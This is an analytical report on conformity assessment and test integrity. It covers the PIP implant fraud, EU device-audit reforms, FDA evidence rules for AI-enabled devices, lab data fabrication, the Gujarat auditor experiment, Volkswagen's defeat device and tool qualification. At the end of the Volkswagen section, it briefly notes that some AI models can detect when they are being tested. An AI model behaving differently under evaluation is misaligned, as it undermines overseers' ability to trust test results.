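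According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not examine the company's business records or have any implants tested. Because the visits were announced, PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone from the auditors, and its founder later admitted to French police that he had told staff to do so. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

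TÜV's auditors could have reviewed the documents very well and still missed this. The approved gel was a real product with real test data, and the file fairly described an implant that PIP could have made. But the factory's production did not match the file, and PIP controlled what the auditors saw there during an announced visit.

Two simple checks would probably have exposed the fraud. One was a chemical test of the gel in finished implants. If three quarters of the implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of two would include at least one of them 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25²). Such a small sample works because the fraud was so widespread. If only one implant in a hundred had been faulty, the notified body would have needed to test about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The type of test also matters, since an implant with the wrong gel might pass a strength test.

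The other check was to compare the gel on the invoices with the amount production required. For example, a factory that makes 50,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 15 tonnes. If it bought only 4 tonnes of the approved gel and had no large stock, the other 11 tonnes must have been something else. To hide this, the company would have to forge invoices or conceal part of its production, and an auditor could compare the invoices with the supplier's records.

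### What the EU Court required in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French discovery. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that she claimed damages from TÜV because PIP had become insolvent. She argued that TÜV would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the directive required of a notified body.

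The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 16 February 2017 (case C-219/15) that notified bodies have no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* adds that the Court gave notified bodies some discretion in how they work, as long as they act with due diligence. National law still determined whether a patient could claim damages.

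There was a reasonable case for this discretion. PIP had paid TÜV to assess a quality system, not to conduct a criminal investigation, and a duty to uncover every fraud would have made notified bodies liable whenever a client deceived them. But the ruling made the duty to investigate depend on evidence, which TÜV was unlikely to find on announced visits without checking invoices or implants. A notified body that checked less would therefore have a duty to investigate less often.

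The German Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim against TÜV in June 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

### Unannounced audits and the plan to reduce them

In 2013, before the ruling, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers, and to their critical subcontractors and suppliers of crucial components, at least every third year. The recommendation was not binding. The 2017 Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory but required them only every fifth year.

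The Regulation also introduced legal requirements for both of the checks that TÜV had left out. The samples that the notified body tests at unannounced audits can come from the factory or the market. For class III devices, regular surveillance must include a test of the materials essential to the device's integrity and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities of material match the number of finished devices.

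The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would loosen several of these rules.

| Check | Regulation in force | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | At least every 12 months | Every 12 months, or every 24 if earlier results were good and no concerns have arisen |
| Unannounced audits | At random, at least every five years | Only because of safety concerns or at an authority's request; short notice also allowed |
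| Samples at unannounced audits | Notified body must test them | Notified body may test them |
| Further class IIa and IIb files after certification | Notified body samples them routinely | Notified body may review them when it has a specific reason |
| Materials and quantities, class III | Required | Required, except for "well-established technology" devices |
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No general expiry, with periodic reviews |

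AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, an Italian analysis, describes the change as a move from scheduled checks to checks prompted by signals. It points out that the proposal also strengthens some scrutiny by letting the Commission or the EU's coordination group of device authorities trigger an extra review of any device when they have well-founded concerns.

The law firm Osborne Clarke reports complaints that yearly sampling of files creates work without obvious safety gains. This may be true of file sampling, but it is a weaker argument against unannounced audits. If those audits find few problems, they could be pointless, or manufacturers could be complying because they know a visit could come.

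If a manufacturer secretly changes a material, there may be no warning until patients are hurt. Under the proposed rule, a company like PIP could expect no surprise visits in the years before surgeons noticed the ruptures. The proposal would keep the quantity check for breast implants unless they counted as well-established technology, so it would not exactly recreate the conditions of the PIP case.

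Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association, wants a more gradual version. Its *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) would start every manufacturer at the strictest of three levels of surveillance. A manufacturer could move to the middle level after three years without a serious incident, a major or recurrent audit failing, or another listed problem, and to the lowest after six. A new problem could send it straight back to a stricter level. Credible information from doctors, patients or the manufacturer's own workers would count, which could have helped with PIP, where employees knew about the silicone.

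Notified bodies earn fees from audits, so they have an interest in keeping more audits. Their plan is still better suited to detecting concealment than the Commission's, because it begins with close surveillance before anyone has a reason for suspicion. Its weakness is that a maker can get lighter surveillance with a clean record, even if the record is clean only because the maker hid its failings well.

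None of this is law yet. The Council of the European Union (2026) reported in June that member states broadly welcomed the proposal but were still examining it. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants notified bodies to make more use of earlier assessments and audits, including those from other member states. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could begin negotiations with the Council.

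### Performance evidence for AI-enabled devices

The FDA reviews AI-enabled devices through the same routes as other medical devices. It has authorised more than a thousand of them, mostly through the 510(k) pathway, and many analyse medical images. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what sponsors should submit for such software.

For software that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans, the FDA would want the company to describe the model and the data used to develop it, and to test the software on patients who were not in that data. Scans from hospitals that contributed no training data make a stronger test, because a model can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners. The company also has to explain how it determined which scans show bleeding, for instance by having three radiologists read each scan independently.

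The results should include sensitivity, the share of bleeds that the software flags, and specificity, the share of scans without a bleed that it does not flag. The FDA wants both reported with confidence intervals and broken down by groups such as age, sex and type of scanner. An average can hide a serious weakness. If the software finds 95 per cent of bleeds in 900 patients under 80 but only 60 per cent in 100 older patients, its overall sensitivity is still 91.5 per cent.

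A reviewer can tell from the file whether the older group is missing or too small. She would need the development records to find out whether developers looked at the test scans while adjusting the model, or dropped difficult scans after seeing the results, because a results table shows neither. Testing the model on scans the company has never had would also reveal inflated results, but the FDA does not normally run such tests itself.

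In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so its maker needs a notified body. The European Commission wants to grade software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences care. According to AboutPharma, software that informs or guides care in non-serious situations would fall into class I, and its maker could declare conformity without a notified body. The requirements for clinical evaluation and technical documentation would remain.

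### Approving changes in advance

A company may want to retrain its model every few months, and submitting a new application for each significant change would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications, how the company will develop, validate and implement them, and their expected impact. If the company follows the plan, it can release those changes without a new application.

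For the brain scan software, the planned change might be to retrain the model on images from newer scanners. The protocol would specify where the new data come from, how the company keeps test scans separate from training scans, and what result the new version must achieve. It might require a test on 400 scans with confirmed bleeds, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity above 90 per cent.

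If the retrained model finds 372 of the 400 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 93 per cent and the interval starts at about 90.5 per cent, so the company can release it, provided it also meets the plan's other criteria. If it finds 368, the measured sensitivity is 92 per cent but the interval starts at about 89.3 per cent, so the company has to keep the old version in use. The company will generally need to go back to the FDA to extend the software to a use that the plan does not cover, such as scans of children.

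The FDA examines the method before the results exist. The advantage over ordinary review is that the company has to choose its pass mark before it knows how the new model performs. But the company runs the later tests itself and keeps the results in its own quality system, so the FDA may not see them unless it asks or inspects.

The protocol therefore has to deal with repeated attempts. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90 per cent should fail, and has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.975²⁰). Tests on the same 400 scans are not fully independent, which lowers the figure, but repeated use also lets developers tune the model to those scans. A reviewer can ask for a limit on attempts or for fresh test data each time. An inspector would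 need a record of every attempt, including the failures, to check whether the company kept to the limit.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has been final since August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 version, which had widened the scope from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, say the guidance covers plans in 510(k), De Novo and PMA applications. The FDA also issued a draft on plans for all kinds of devices in August 2024, which Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* lists separately.

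The Commission's reform would introduce similar plans in the EU. A notified body and a manufacturer could agree on a plan "where appropriate", and the manufacturer could then make the changes the plan covers without first informing the notified body.

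## Keeping test data honest: laboratory rules and auditor incentives

A reviewer who works from a file has to trust that someone carried out the tests it describes. In the early 1970s, US regulators trusted Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a private company near Chicago that tested chemicals on animals for their manufacturers. IBT was the country's largest such laboratory and did more than a third of the toxicology testing in private laboratories. Its staff made up some of the data, and the rules that safety-testing laboratories follow today began largely as a response.

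### Industrial Bio-Test

The best-documented cases are two-year rat studies for the chemical company Monsanto. In such studies, technicians feed groups of rats different doses of a chemical, weigh the animals regularly and examine the organs of each one that dies. They compare the results with those from rats that received none of the chemical.

At IBT, technicians skipped some weighings, and an assistant later testified that he had watched the scientist in charge make up the missing weights. Some dead rats were left in their cages until they had decomposed too far to examine, and staff secretly replaced dead animals with live ones. Such a replacement can spoil a two-year study even if everything else is honest, because a rat added in month 18 has only six months to develop a tumour.

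The criminal case concerned an antibacterial ingredient in soap. According to the indictment, the report described a 24-month study when many of the rats had been studied for far less time, and its tables understated how many died.

Monsanto also influenced the wording of a report on one of its PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. IBT's draft called the product "slightly tumorigenic", but after a Monsanto manager objected, IBT changed the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". A client can ask for such a change even when every measurement in the study is real, so better record-keeping would not necessarily have prevented it.

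The fraud began to emerge in 1976, when the FDA found inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies and looked more closely at the company. A court convicted three former IBT officials in 1983. One had worked for Monsanto before and after his time at IBT. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them then needed lengthy retesting.

A wider FDA survey found problems similar to IBT's at other laboratories, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page for quality professionals. In December 1978 the FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations, which form Part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They took effect in June 1979, and the EPA later adopted standards consistent with them.

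### How good laboratory practice works

GLP covers safety studies on animals, cells and other test systems, but not trials on people. It sets no limit on how toxic a product may be. Its main purpose is to let an outsider reconstruct a study from the records.

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump has to show that the tubing does not cause allergies. It hires a laboratory to apply an extract of the plastic to guinea pigs and look for skin reactions. Under Part 58, the study would go like this:

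1. Before the work starts, the laboratory writes a protocol with the study's objectives and all its methods, and the pump maker approves it. The protocol might fix the number of animals, their starting weight and the scale for scoring red skin. The laboratory can change it later, but has to record each change and the reason for it.
2. The laboratory names a study director, one scientist who is responsible for the whole study, including the interpretation of the results.
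3. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work while it is going on and checks the final report against the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory.
4. Technicians record each observation promptly, then sign and date it. If they correct an entry, the original has to stay legible.
5. The study director writes a final report, which has to mention anything that may have affected the quality of the data. Each scientist involved signs and dates their own part.
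6. The protocol, raw data, specimens and report go into an archive with restricted access. The laboratory generally has to keep the records for at least two years after the FDA approves the product, or five years after the results go to the FDA.
7. The FDA can inspect the laboratory and its records. If the laboratory refuses, the FDA will not consider the study.
8. The FDA can disqualify a laboratory whose breaches undermined the validity of its studies, if milder measures have failed or probably would. Studies that the laboratory starts after that cannot support an application.

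These rules make data much more work to fabricate. To invent one guinea pig's weight, a dishonest technician would need a signed sheet from the right day that is consistent with the animal's other weights and with any tissue samples. IBT's report contained weights that were not recorded on any sheet, which an inspector could have discovered by asking for the sheets.

These safeguards still have weak points. The quality unit is independent of the study but not of the laboratory, which pays the unit's staff. The regulations also exempt the unit's findings from routine FDA inspection. Device makers' internal audit reports had the same protection until February 2026.

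ENSSER, a European network of scientists that campaigns on environmental risk, argues that governments should have created an independent testing system after the frauds at IBT and, in the 1990s, at Craven Laboratories. Instead, it says, they promoted GLP, a quality management system that does not guarantee good science. That description of GLP is fair, since a laboratory can keep immaculate records of a badly designed study, but it is a weaker argument for abolishing GLP, because an independent laboratory would also need a protocol and raw data that others could check.

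GLP also made it easier to use data in more than one country. In 1981, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own GLP principles and a system for the mutual acceptance of data. If a Japanese laboratory tests whether a pesticide harms fish and follows an OECD test guideline and the GLP principles, the German and Canadian authorities have to accept the data for their own assessments. They cannot ask for another fish study just because the first one took place abroad.

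Each authority can draw its own conclusions, so Germany could ban the pesticide and Canada allow it on the basis of the same study. But both must rely on Japan's inspectors, because each participating country monitors its own laboratories. One lax inspectorate could let bad data into every participating country, so the OECD has countries evaluate one another's inspection programmes.

### Copied data in device files

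In February 2024 the FDA warned that a growing number of contract laboratories, including many in China and India, were fabricating the data they supplied to device makers or copying it from other submissions. The notice, *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), told makers to check the results themselves before submitting them. Makers have this duty even when they hire a laboratory with ASCA accreditation.

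In September 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou, after inspections found failures in data management, quality assurance and animal care. In May 2025 it announced it would reject all study data from both laboratories until they had dealt with the problems.

*FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data* (Mezher, 2025) describes what the FDA found in Mid-Link's reports. Groups of guinea pigs from different dates had identical sets of starting weights, and cell toxicity tests from different dates had identical or nearly identical results. In a study on pigs, the bleeding scores and weight gains were implausible.

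Identical weights in two groups of animals are strong evidence that the match is not a coincidence. Suppose guinea pigs arrive at any whole-gram weight from 300 to 349 grams, all equally likely. The chance that two groups of ten have the same weights in the same order is one in 50¹⁰, or about one in 100,000 trillion. Real weights cluster, so a match is somewhat more likely than this, but still far too unlikely for chance to explain repeated matches.

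The FDA could see the matches because it held files from many companies. A device maker that hired Mid-Link for a single study would have seen one plausible list of weights. The FDA acknowledged that a maker may struggle to recognise data copied from another company's submission, but expects it to notice obviously improbable results. A maker can reasonably be expected to notice an impossible weight gain in a pig, but comparing submissions is the only reliable way to detect copied data, and the regulator is much better placed to do this than any applicant.

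The third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, shows what an inspection can add. The warning letter, the FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), describes a visit in January 2025 that found breaches of nearly every rule in the list above:

- In nine guinea pig studies under four different study directors, six pages of raw data were photocopies, including the technicians' signatures.
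- In studies of materials implanted in rabbit muscle, staff had apparently photocopied one week's observations and changed only the week number and the date.
- The study director used report templates in which the results and conclusions were already filled in.
- Of 26 studies that the inspectors asked for, 14 were missing from the quality unit's master schedule.
- The pathologist had not signed the final reports of any of the seven muscle studies that the inspectors reviewed.

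The FDA told the laboratory on 27 December that inspectors were coming, and somebody modified all the study folders on the archivist's hard drive on or about 5 January, the day before the inspection began. Unlike PIP, which could clear away its silicone before a visit, the laboratory could not create years of separate handwritten sheets in ten days. The rules on raw data therefore made even an announced inspection useful.

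CCIC Huatongwei blamed some of the anomalies on a pathologist who had since resigned. The FDA (2026) did not accept this explanation, because Part 58 makes the study director responsible for the whole study, and the director had signed the pathology records. The laboratory had also supported its reply with documents from SDWH, whose data the FDA was already rejecting.

On 12 June 2026 the FDA rejected all study data from CCIC Huatongwei as well. It repeated its general warning to device makers on 25 June, according to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026). In July 2026 the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed all three laboratories as ones whose data the agency would reject until they adequately addressed the problems.

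Other regulators have similar trouble. In June 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved to withdraw its recognition of SLG-CPC, a Chinese laboratory that tested wireless equipment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026), the laboratory admitted copying data between reports. The FCC found 33 equipment registrations that had apparently relied on identical test reports, some for entirely different products.

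Being separate companies from the makers whose products they tested did not make these laboratories honest. An invented study costs less than a real one, and a client who receives a pass on time has little reason to question it. The makers eventually lost, because the FDA could not clear devices that depended on the data, but a laboratory can disregard that risk if it expects nobody to compare its reports.

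### The Gujarat audit experiment

If the problem is that a company chooses and pays its own tester, a regulator could have someone else do both. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried this with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

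Gujarat required annual environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited several times, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. An auditor with a reputation for reporting violations could expect to lose customers.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. The other half continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

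1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

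A single back-check cannot prove that an auditor lied, because a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. But that variation should produce differences in both directions. If an auditor's readings are nearly always lower than the back-checks and just within the legal limit, changes in the weather or in production are unlikely to explain the pattern.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. For particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, whereas independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The regulator could therefore learn very little from the reports about which plants were polluting.

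Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other group. Much of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator kept its toughest penalties for extreme violations.

Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so the comparison is good evidence that the package as a whole caused these changes. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

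The experiment cannot show which part of the package produced the effect, because random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the back-checks all started together at the same plants. Back-checks alone might have been enough, even with plants still choosing their auditors, or auditors might mainly have needed a fee that covered the cost of real measurements. A regulator that could afford only one of these changes could not tell from the study which to choose.

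The pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later. The researchers could compare the two years, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real, so this comparison is much weaker than the main one. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks properly, the researchers would have had to split the plants into eight groups of about 59, one for each combination, and those groups might have been too small to detect modest effects.

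The result still matters for other kinds of conformity assessment. In the EU, the manufacturer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. A notified body that refuses certification may lose the customer, even though the assessor's salary is safe. The experiment suggests that this incentive can greatly affect reports, though the effect could be smaller in the EU, where notified bodies are supervised more tightly than Gujarat's auditors were. The question of who selects the auditor also arises for AI systems.

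### Volkswagen's defeat device

Honest laboratories and well-paid auditors cannot help much if a product behaves differently when it is being tested. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to US regulators that its diesel cars did this. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software that caused it.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. To certify a car, technicians put it on rollers in a laboratory and a driver follows a published sequence of speeds, called a drive cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust. Everybody uses the same cycle, which makes the results comparable but also lets a carmaker know exactly what the test will involve.

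According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect whether the car was being tested. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017) extracted the engine software and showed how part of this detection worked. The software compared the distance the car had covered since it started with stored profiles of the official test cycles. For example, a car that has gone two kilometres after three minutes cannot be on a cycle that covers only one kilometre in that time. If the distance matched none of the profiles, the car switched to its road settings. Volkswagen's documentation described the function as related to engine noise.

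When using the road settings, the car ran its pollution controls at reduced strength. Depending on the engine, this saved fuel, reduced wear on the soot filter, or used less of the fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Such a design is known as a defeat device under US law, which already prohibited it. Carmakers also had to disclose software that weakened the pollution controls, but Volkswagen did not disclose this function.

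Engineers at West Virginia University found the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had paid them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. They put portable instruments in the boots of two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, and a BMW. They drove the cars around California and took one of the Volkswagens to Seattle and back. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit.

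California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested the same Volkswagens on its rollers, and they passed. The certification data were therefore real, and an independent laboratory had reproduced them, so an auditor who checked Volkswagen's raw data against its report would have found nothing wrong.

After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. The California regulator then tested updated cars on the road and on a modified laboratory cycle that ran one section of the official test over and over. Emissions rose as the cycle went on. Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device only after the regulators refused to certify the following year's diesel models.

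The regulators made three main changes. A week after it announced the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car outside the official cycle, under any conditions that a driver could reasonably meet in normal use. In September 2017, the EU began to require road tests with portable instruments for new types of car. At first a diesel could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, but the EU later tightened this allowance. The EU also requires carmakers to describe any software that changes how the pollution controls work.

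Since September 2020, EU authorities have also had to test a minimum number of cars already in use. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

A car's software can detect a road test, though less easily than a laboratory test. The EU's road test sets limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a carmaker could in theory write software that relaxes emissions controls outside those limits. An unpublished test is harder to cheat, but it gives the manufacturer less certainty about what it has to pass. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

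### Fabrication, bias and test recognition

These cases involve three different failures. The first is fabrication, in which somebody reports data with no real measurement behind them, as with the photocopied observations in Suzhou. The second is biased reporting, in which somebody makes real observations but selects, omits or describes them in a way that favours one result. In the third, a product behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

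Test data can be biased even when every recorded number is genuine. Eurofins, a large contract testing company, has a laboratory in Horsham, Pennsylvania, that counts microorganisms in drug makers' samples by growing them on plates. According to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data*, the company admitted that some analysts had recorded plate results only in certain circumstances. If an analyst examined 20 plates, found too many microorganisms on three and recorded only the other 17, the client would see no failures.

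The Gujarat reports probably contained both fabricated figures, such as a value just below the limit written down without any measurement, and biased ones, such as a reading taken only when the plant was running at half speed. The new system reduced auditors' motive to produce either kind.

| Failure | Rule that answers it | What a repeat of the official test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data | Signed raw data that the laboratory must keep, and that inspectors can compare across studies | A different result, unless the product happens to be as good as the invented data suggest |
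| Biased reporting | An assessor whom the maker neither chooses nor pays, with random back-checks | A less favourable result, if the repeat reports every measurement |
| Product behaves differently under test | Tests that the maker cannot predict, under conditions of normal use | The same favourable result |

A protocol fixed in advance also helps against bias, because an inspector can see, for example, that it called for 20 plates and the report covers only 17. It does not help when the scientist has discretion over the wording, as Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories did when it replaced "slightly tumorigenic" at Monsanto's request. An assessor who does not depend on the client is much freer to refuse such a request.

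## Qualifying the tools and models that produce evidence

Much of the evidence for a modern product passes through software, and a bug in that software can make a reported result wrong even if the laboratory signed, dated and archived every reading. Compilers turn source code into instructions a computer can run, test programs compare results with expected values, and simulations replace some tests. Tool qualification means showing that such a tool is reliable enough for people to use its output without checking it separately.

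The standards for aircraft, cars and industrial machinery require more evidence that a tool works correctly when its errors could do more harm and are less likely to be noticed. A text editor that could corrupt a line of code needs no qualification because other engineers will read and test the code, but a program that turns diagrams into flight-control code needs extensive qualification if nobody reads its output.

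### The aviation rule

Airliner software usually follows DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* accepts DO-178C as a way to show that software complies. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises both standards and lets a company use another method that EASA approves and that keeps the software equally safe.

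Under DO-178C, each piece of software gets a level based on the worst effect its failure could have: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, a tool needs qualification when it does a job that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Most compilers therefore don't need qualification, because engineers test the compiled program itself and have a good chance of finding the compiler's errors.

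DO-178C sorts the tools that do need qualification by three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a check and could fail to detect an error, and the company also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing other work, such as a different check.
3. The tool could fail to detect an error, but the company drops only the check that the tool automates.

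The criterion and the software level together set the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

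At TQL-5, the company using the tool writes down what the tool must do for the project, installs it on the computers where engineers will use it, and tests it there. Nobody has to examine how the tool works inside. At TQL-4, the tool's developer must also describe all of its functions, including those the project does not need, give more detail about its architecture, and verify that the tool matches the description (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*).

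The requirements at the top three levels resemble those for airborne software itself. At TQL-3, the developer's tests must run every statement in the tool's code. At TQL-2, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At TQL-1, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, and must exercise any external components the tool calls, such as file-handling routines.

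It makes sense to qualify tools that can insert an error much more strictly than tools that can only miss one. An error that a code generator inserts stays in the software unless a later test finds it. A checking tool does harm only if a programmer makes an error and both the tool and the remaining checks miss it.

The software level comes from the hazard assessment, so underestimating a hazard also lowers the requirements for tools. If engineers rate a catastrophic failure as major, the code generator needs only TQL-3.

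A tool can also pass every test and still be wrong for the job because its requirements were wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this narrow claim because MCAS pushed the nose down as Boeing had specified. DO-178C leaves it to the engineers of the wider system to judge whether the requirements make sense. DO-330 is stricter for tools. It requires the user to check that the tool's requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and then to run the tool to see whether it meets the project's needs.

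### Vehicles and industrial equipment

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assigns each tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on two ratings, tool impact and error detection. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the vehicle or cause the tool to miss one, and TI1 if it could do neither. Error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that its process would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise.

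| Tool impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For other tools, ISO 26262 offers four methods: relying on experience from earlier use, evaluating how the developer built the tool, testing the tool, or using one whose developer followed a safety standard. The choice depends partly on the risk of the car function, which the standard grades from A to D. For a TCL3 tool used on a grade D function, such as brake control, the standard recommends testing the tool or using one built to a safety standard more strongly than relying on earlier use.

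IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, has only three classes of tool. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the program that runs the machine. A T2 tool tests or checks the program and could miss a fault but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, could create a fault. For T2 and T3 tools, the company needs a document that defines the tool's behaviour and an assessment of how the tool could fail. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that the tool behaves as documented.

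### A static analyser under both rules

Suppose a company writes level A flight-control software. Its coding standard has 80 rules, one of which forbids dividing by a number that could be zero. Until now, engineers have checked every file against the rules by reading it. The company wants to replace this manual review with a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it.

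If the analyser replaces only this part of the manual review, it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Pothon gives a nearly identical example. The company gets credit for only one objective, that the source code conforms to the coding standard. To qualify the analyser, the company might write two files for each of the 80 rules, one that breaks the rule and one that follows it, and confirm that the analyser flags only the 80 files out of 160 that break a rule. Engineers still have to review whether the code meets the requirements.

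The company might then argue that it can skip some of the tests that feed the software extreme values, because the analyser finds every possible division by zero. Those tests are a different check from the one the analyser automates, so criterion 2 applies and the analyser needs TQL-4. Pothon notes that if the vendor will not provide the documents for TQL-4, the company can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but the credit then covers only the code that the tool checked. Here, the company would still have to run the extreme-value tests.

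If the analyser also repairs the code and nobody verifies the repairs, it needs TQL-1 because it could insert an error. The same analyser can therefore need TQL-5, TQL-4 or TQL-1, depending on how the company uses its output, so a vendor cannot sell a tool as qualified for every purpose. The company claims qualification separately for each aircraft system.

Under the vehicle rule, the analyser has impact level TI2 because it could miss an error. If the company also runs thorough tests that would almost certainly expose a missed division by zero, it can claim detection level TD1. The analyser is then at confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. If the company drops the tests and relies on the analyser alone, detection falls to TD3 and the analyser is at TCL3.

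Both rules require more proof for a tool that replaces other checks. When those checks remain, the aviation rule still requires TQL-5, while the vehicle rule may require nothing. The vehicle rule saves work, but it depends on the company's opinion of its own tests and works only if those tests do not miss the same errors as the tool. If engineers use the analyser's list of suspicious lines to decide what to test, a faulty line that the analyser misses may not be tested either.

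### Simulations that replace tests

When a company submits a simulation result in place of a physical test, the result can be wrong even if the program has no bugs, because the program may solve the wrong equations. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard that addresses this problem for medical devices. The two Vs stand for verification, which means checking whether the computer solves the equations correctly, and validation, which means checking whether the equations describe reality well enough.

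The standard starts from the context of use, meaning the specific question the model helps to answer and how much the answer depends on the model's output. Suppose a company makes a heart stent in 30 sizes and has to show that none will crack after years of heartbeats. It could use a simulation to find the size under most stress and then test that size on a bench. Or it could submit the simulation for all 30 sizes and test none. The model is the same in both cases and a cracked stent is just as dangerous, but in the second case there is no bench test that could reveal an error in the model before patients receive the stent.

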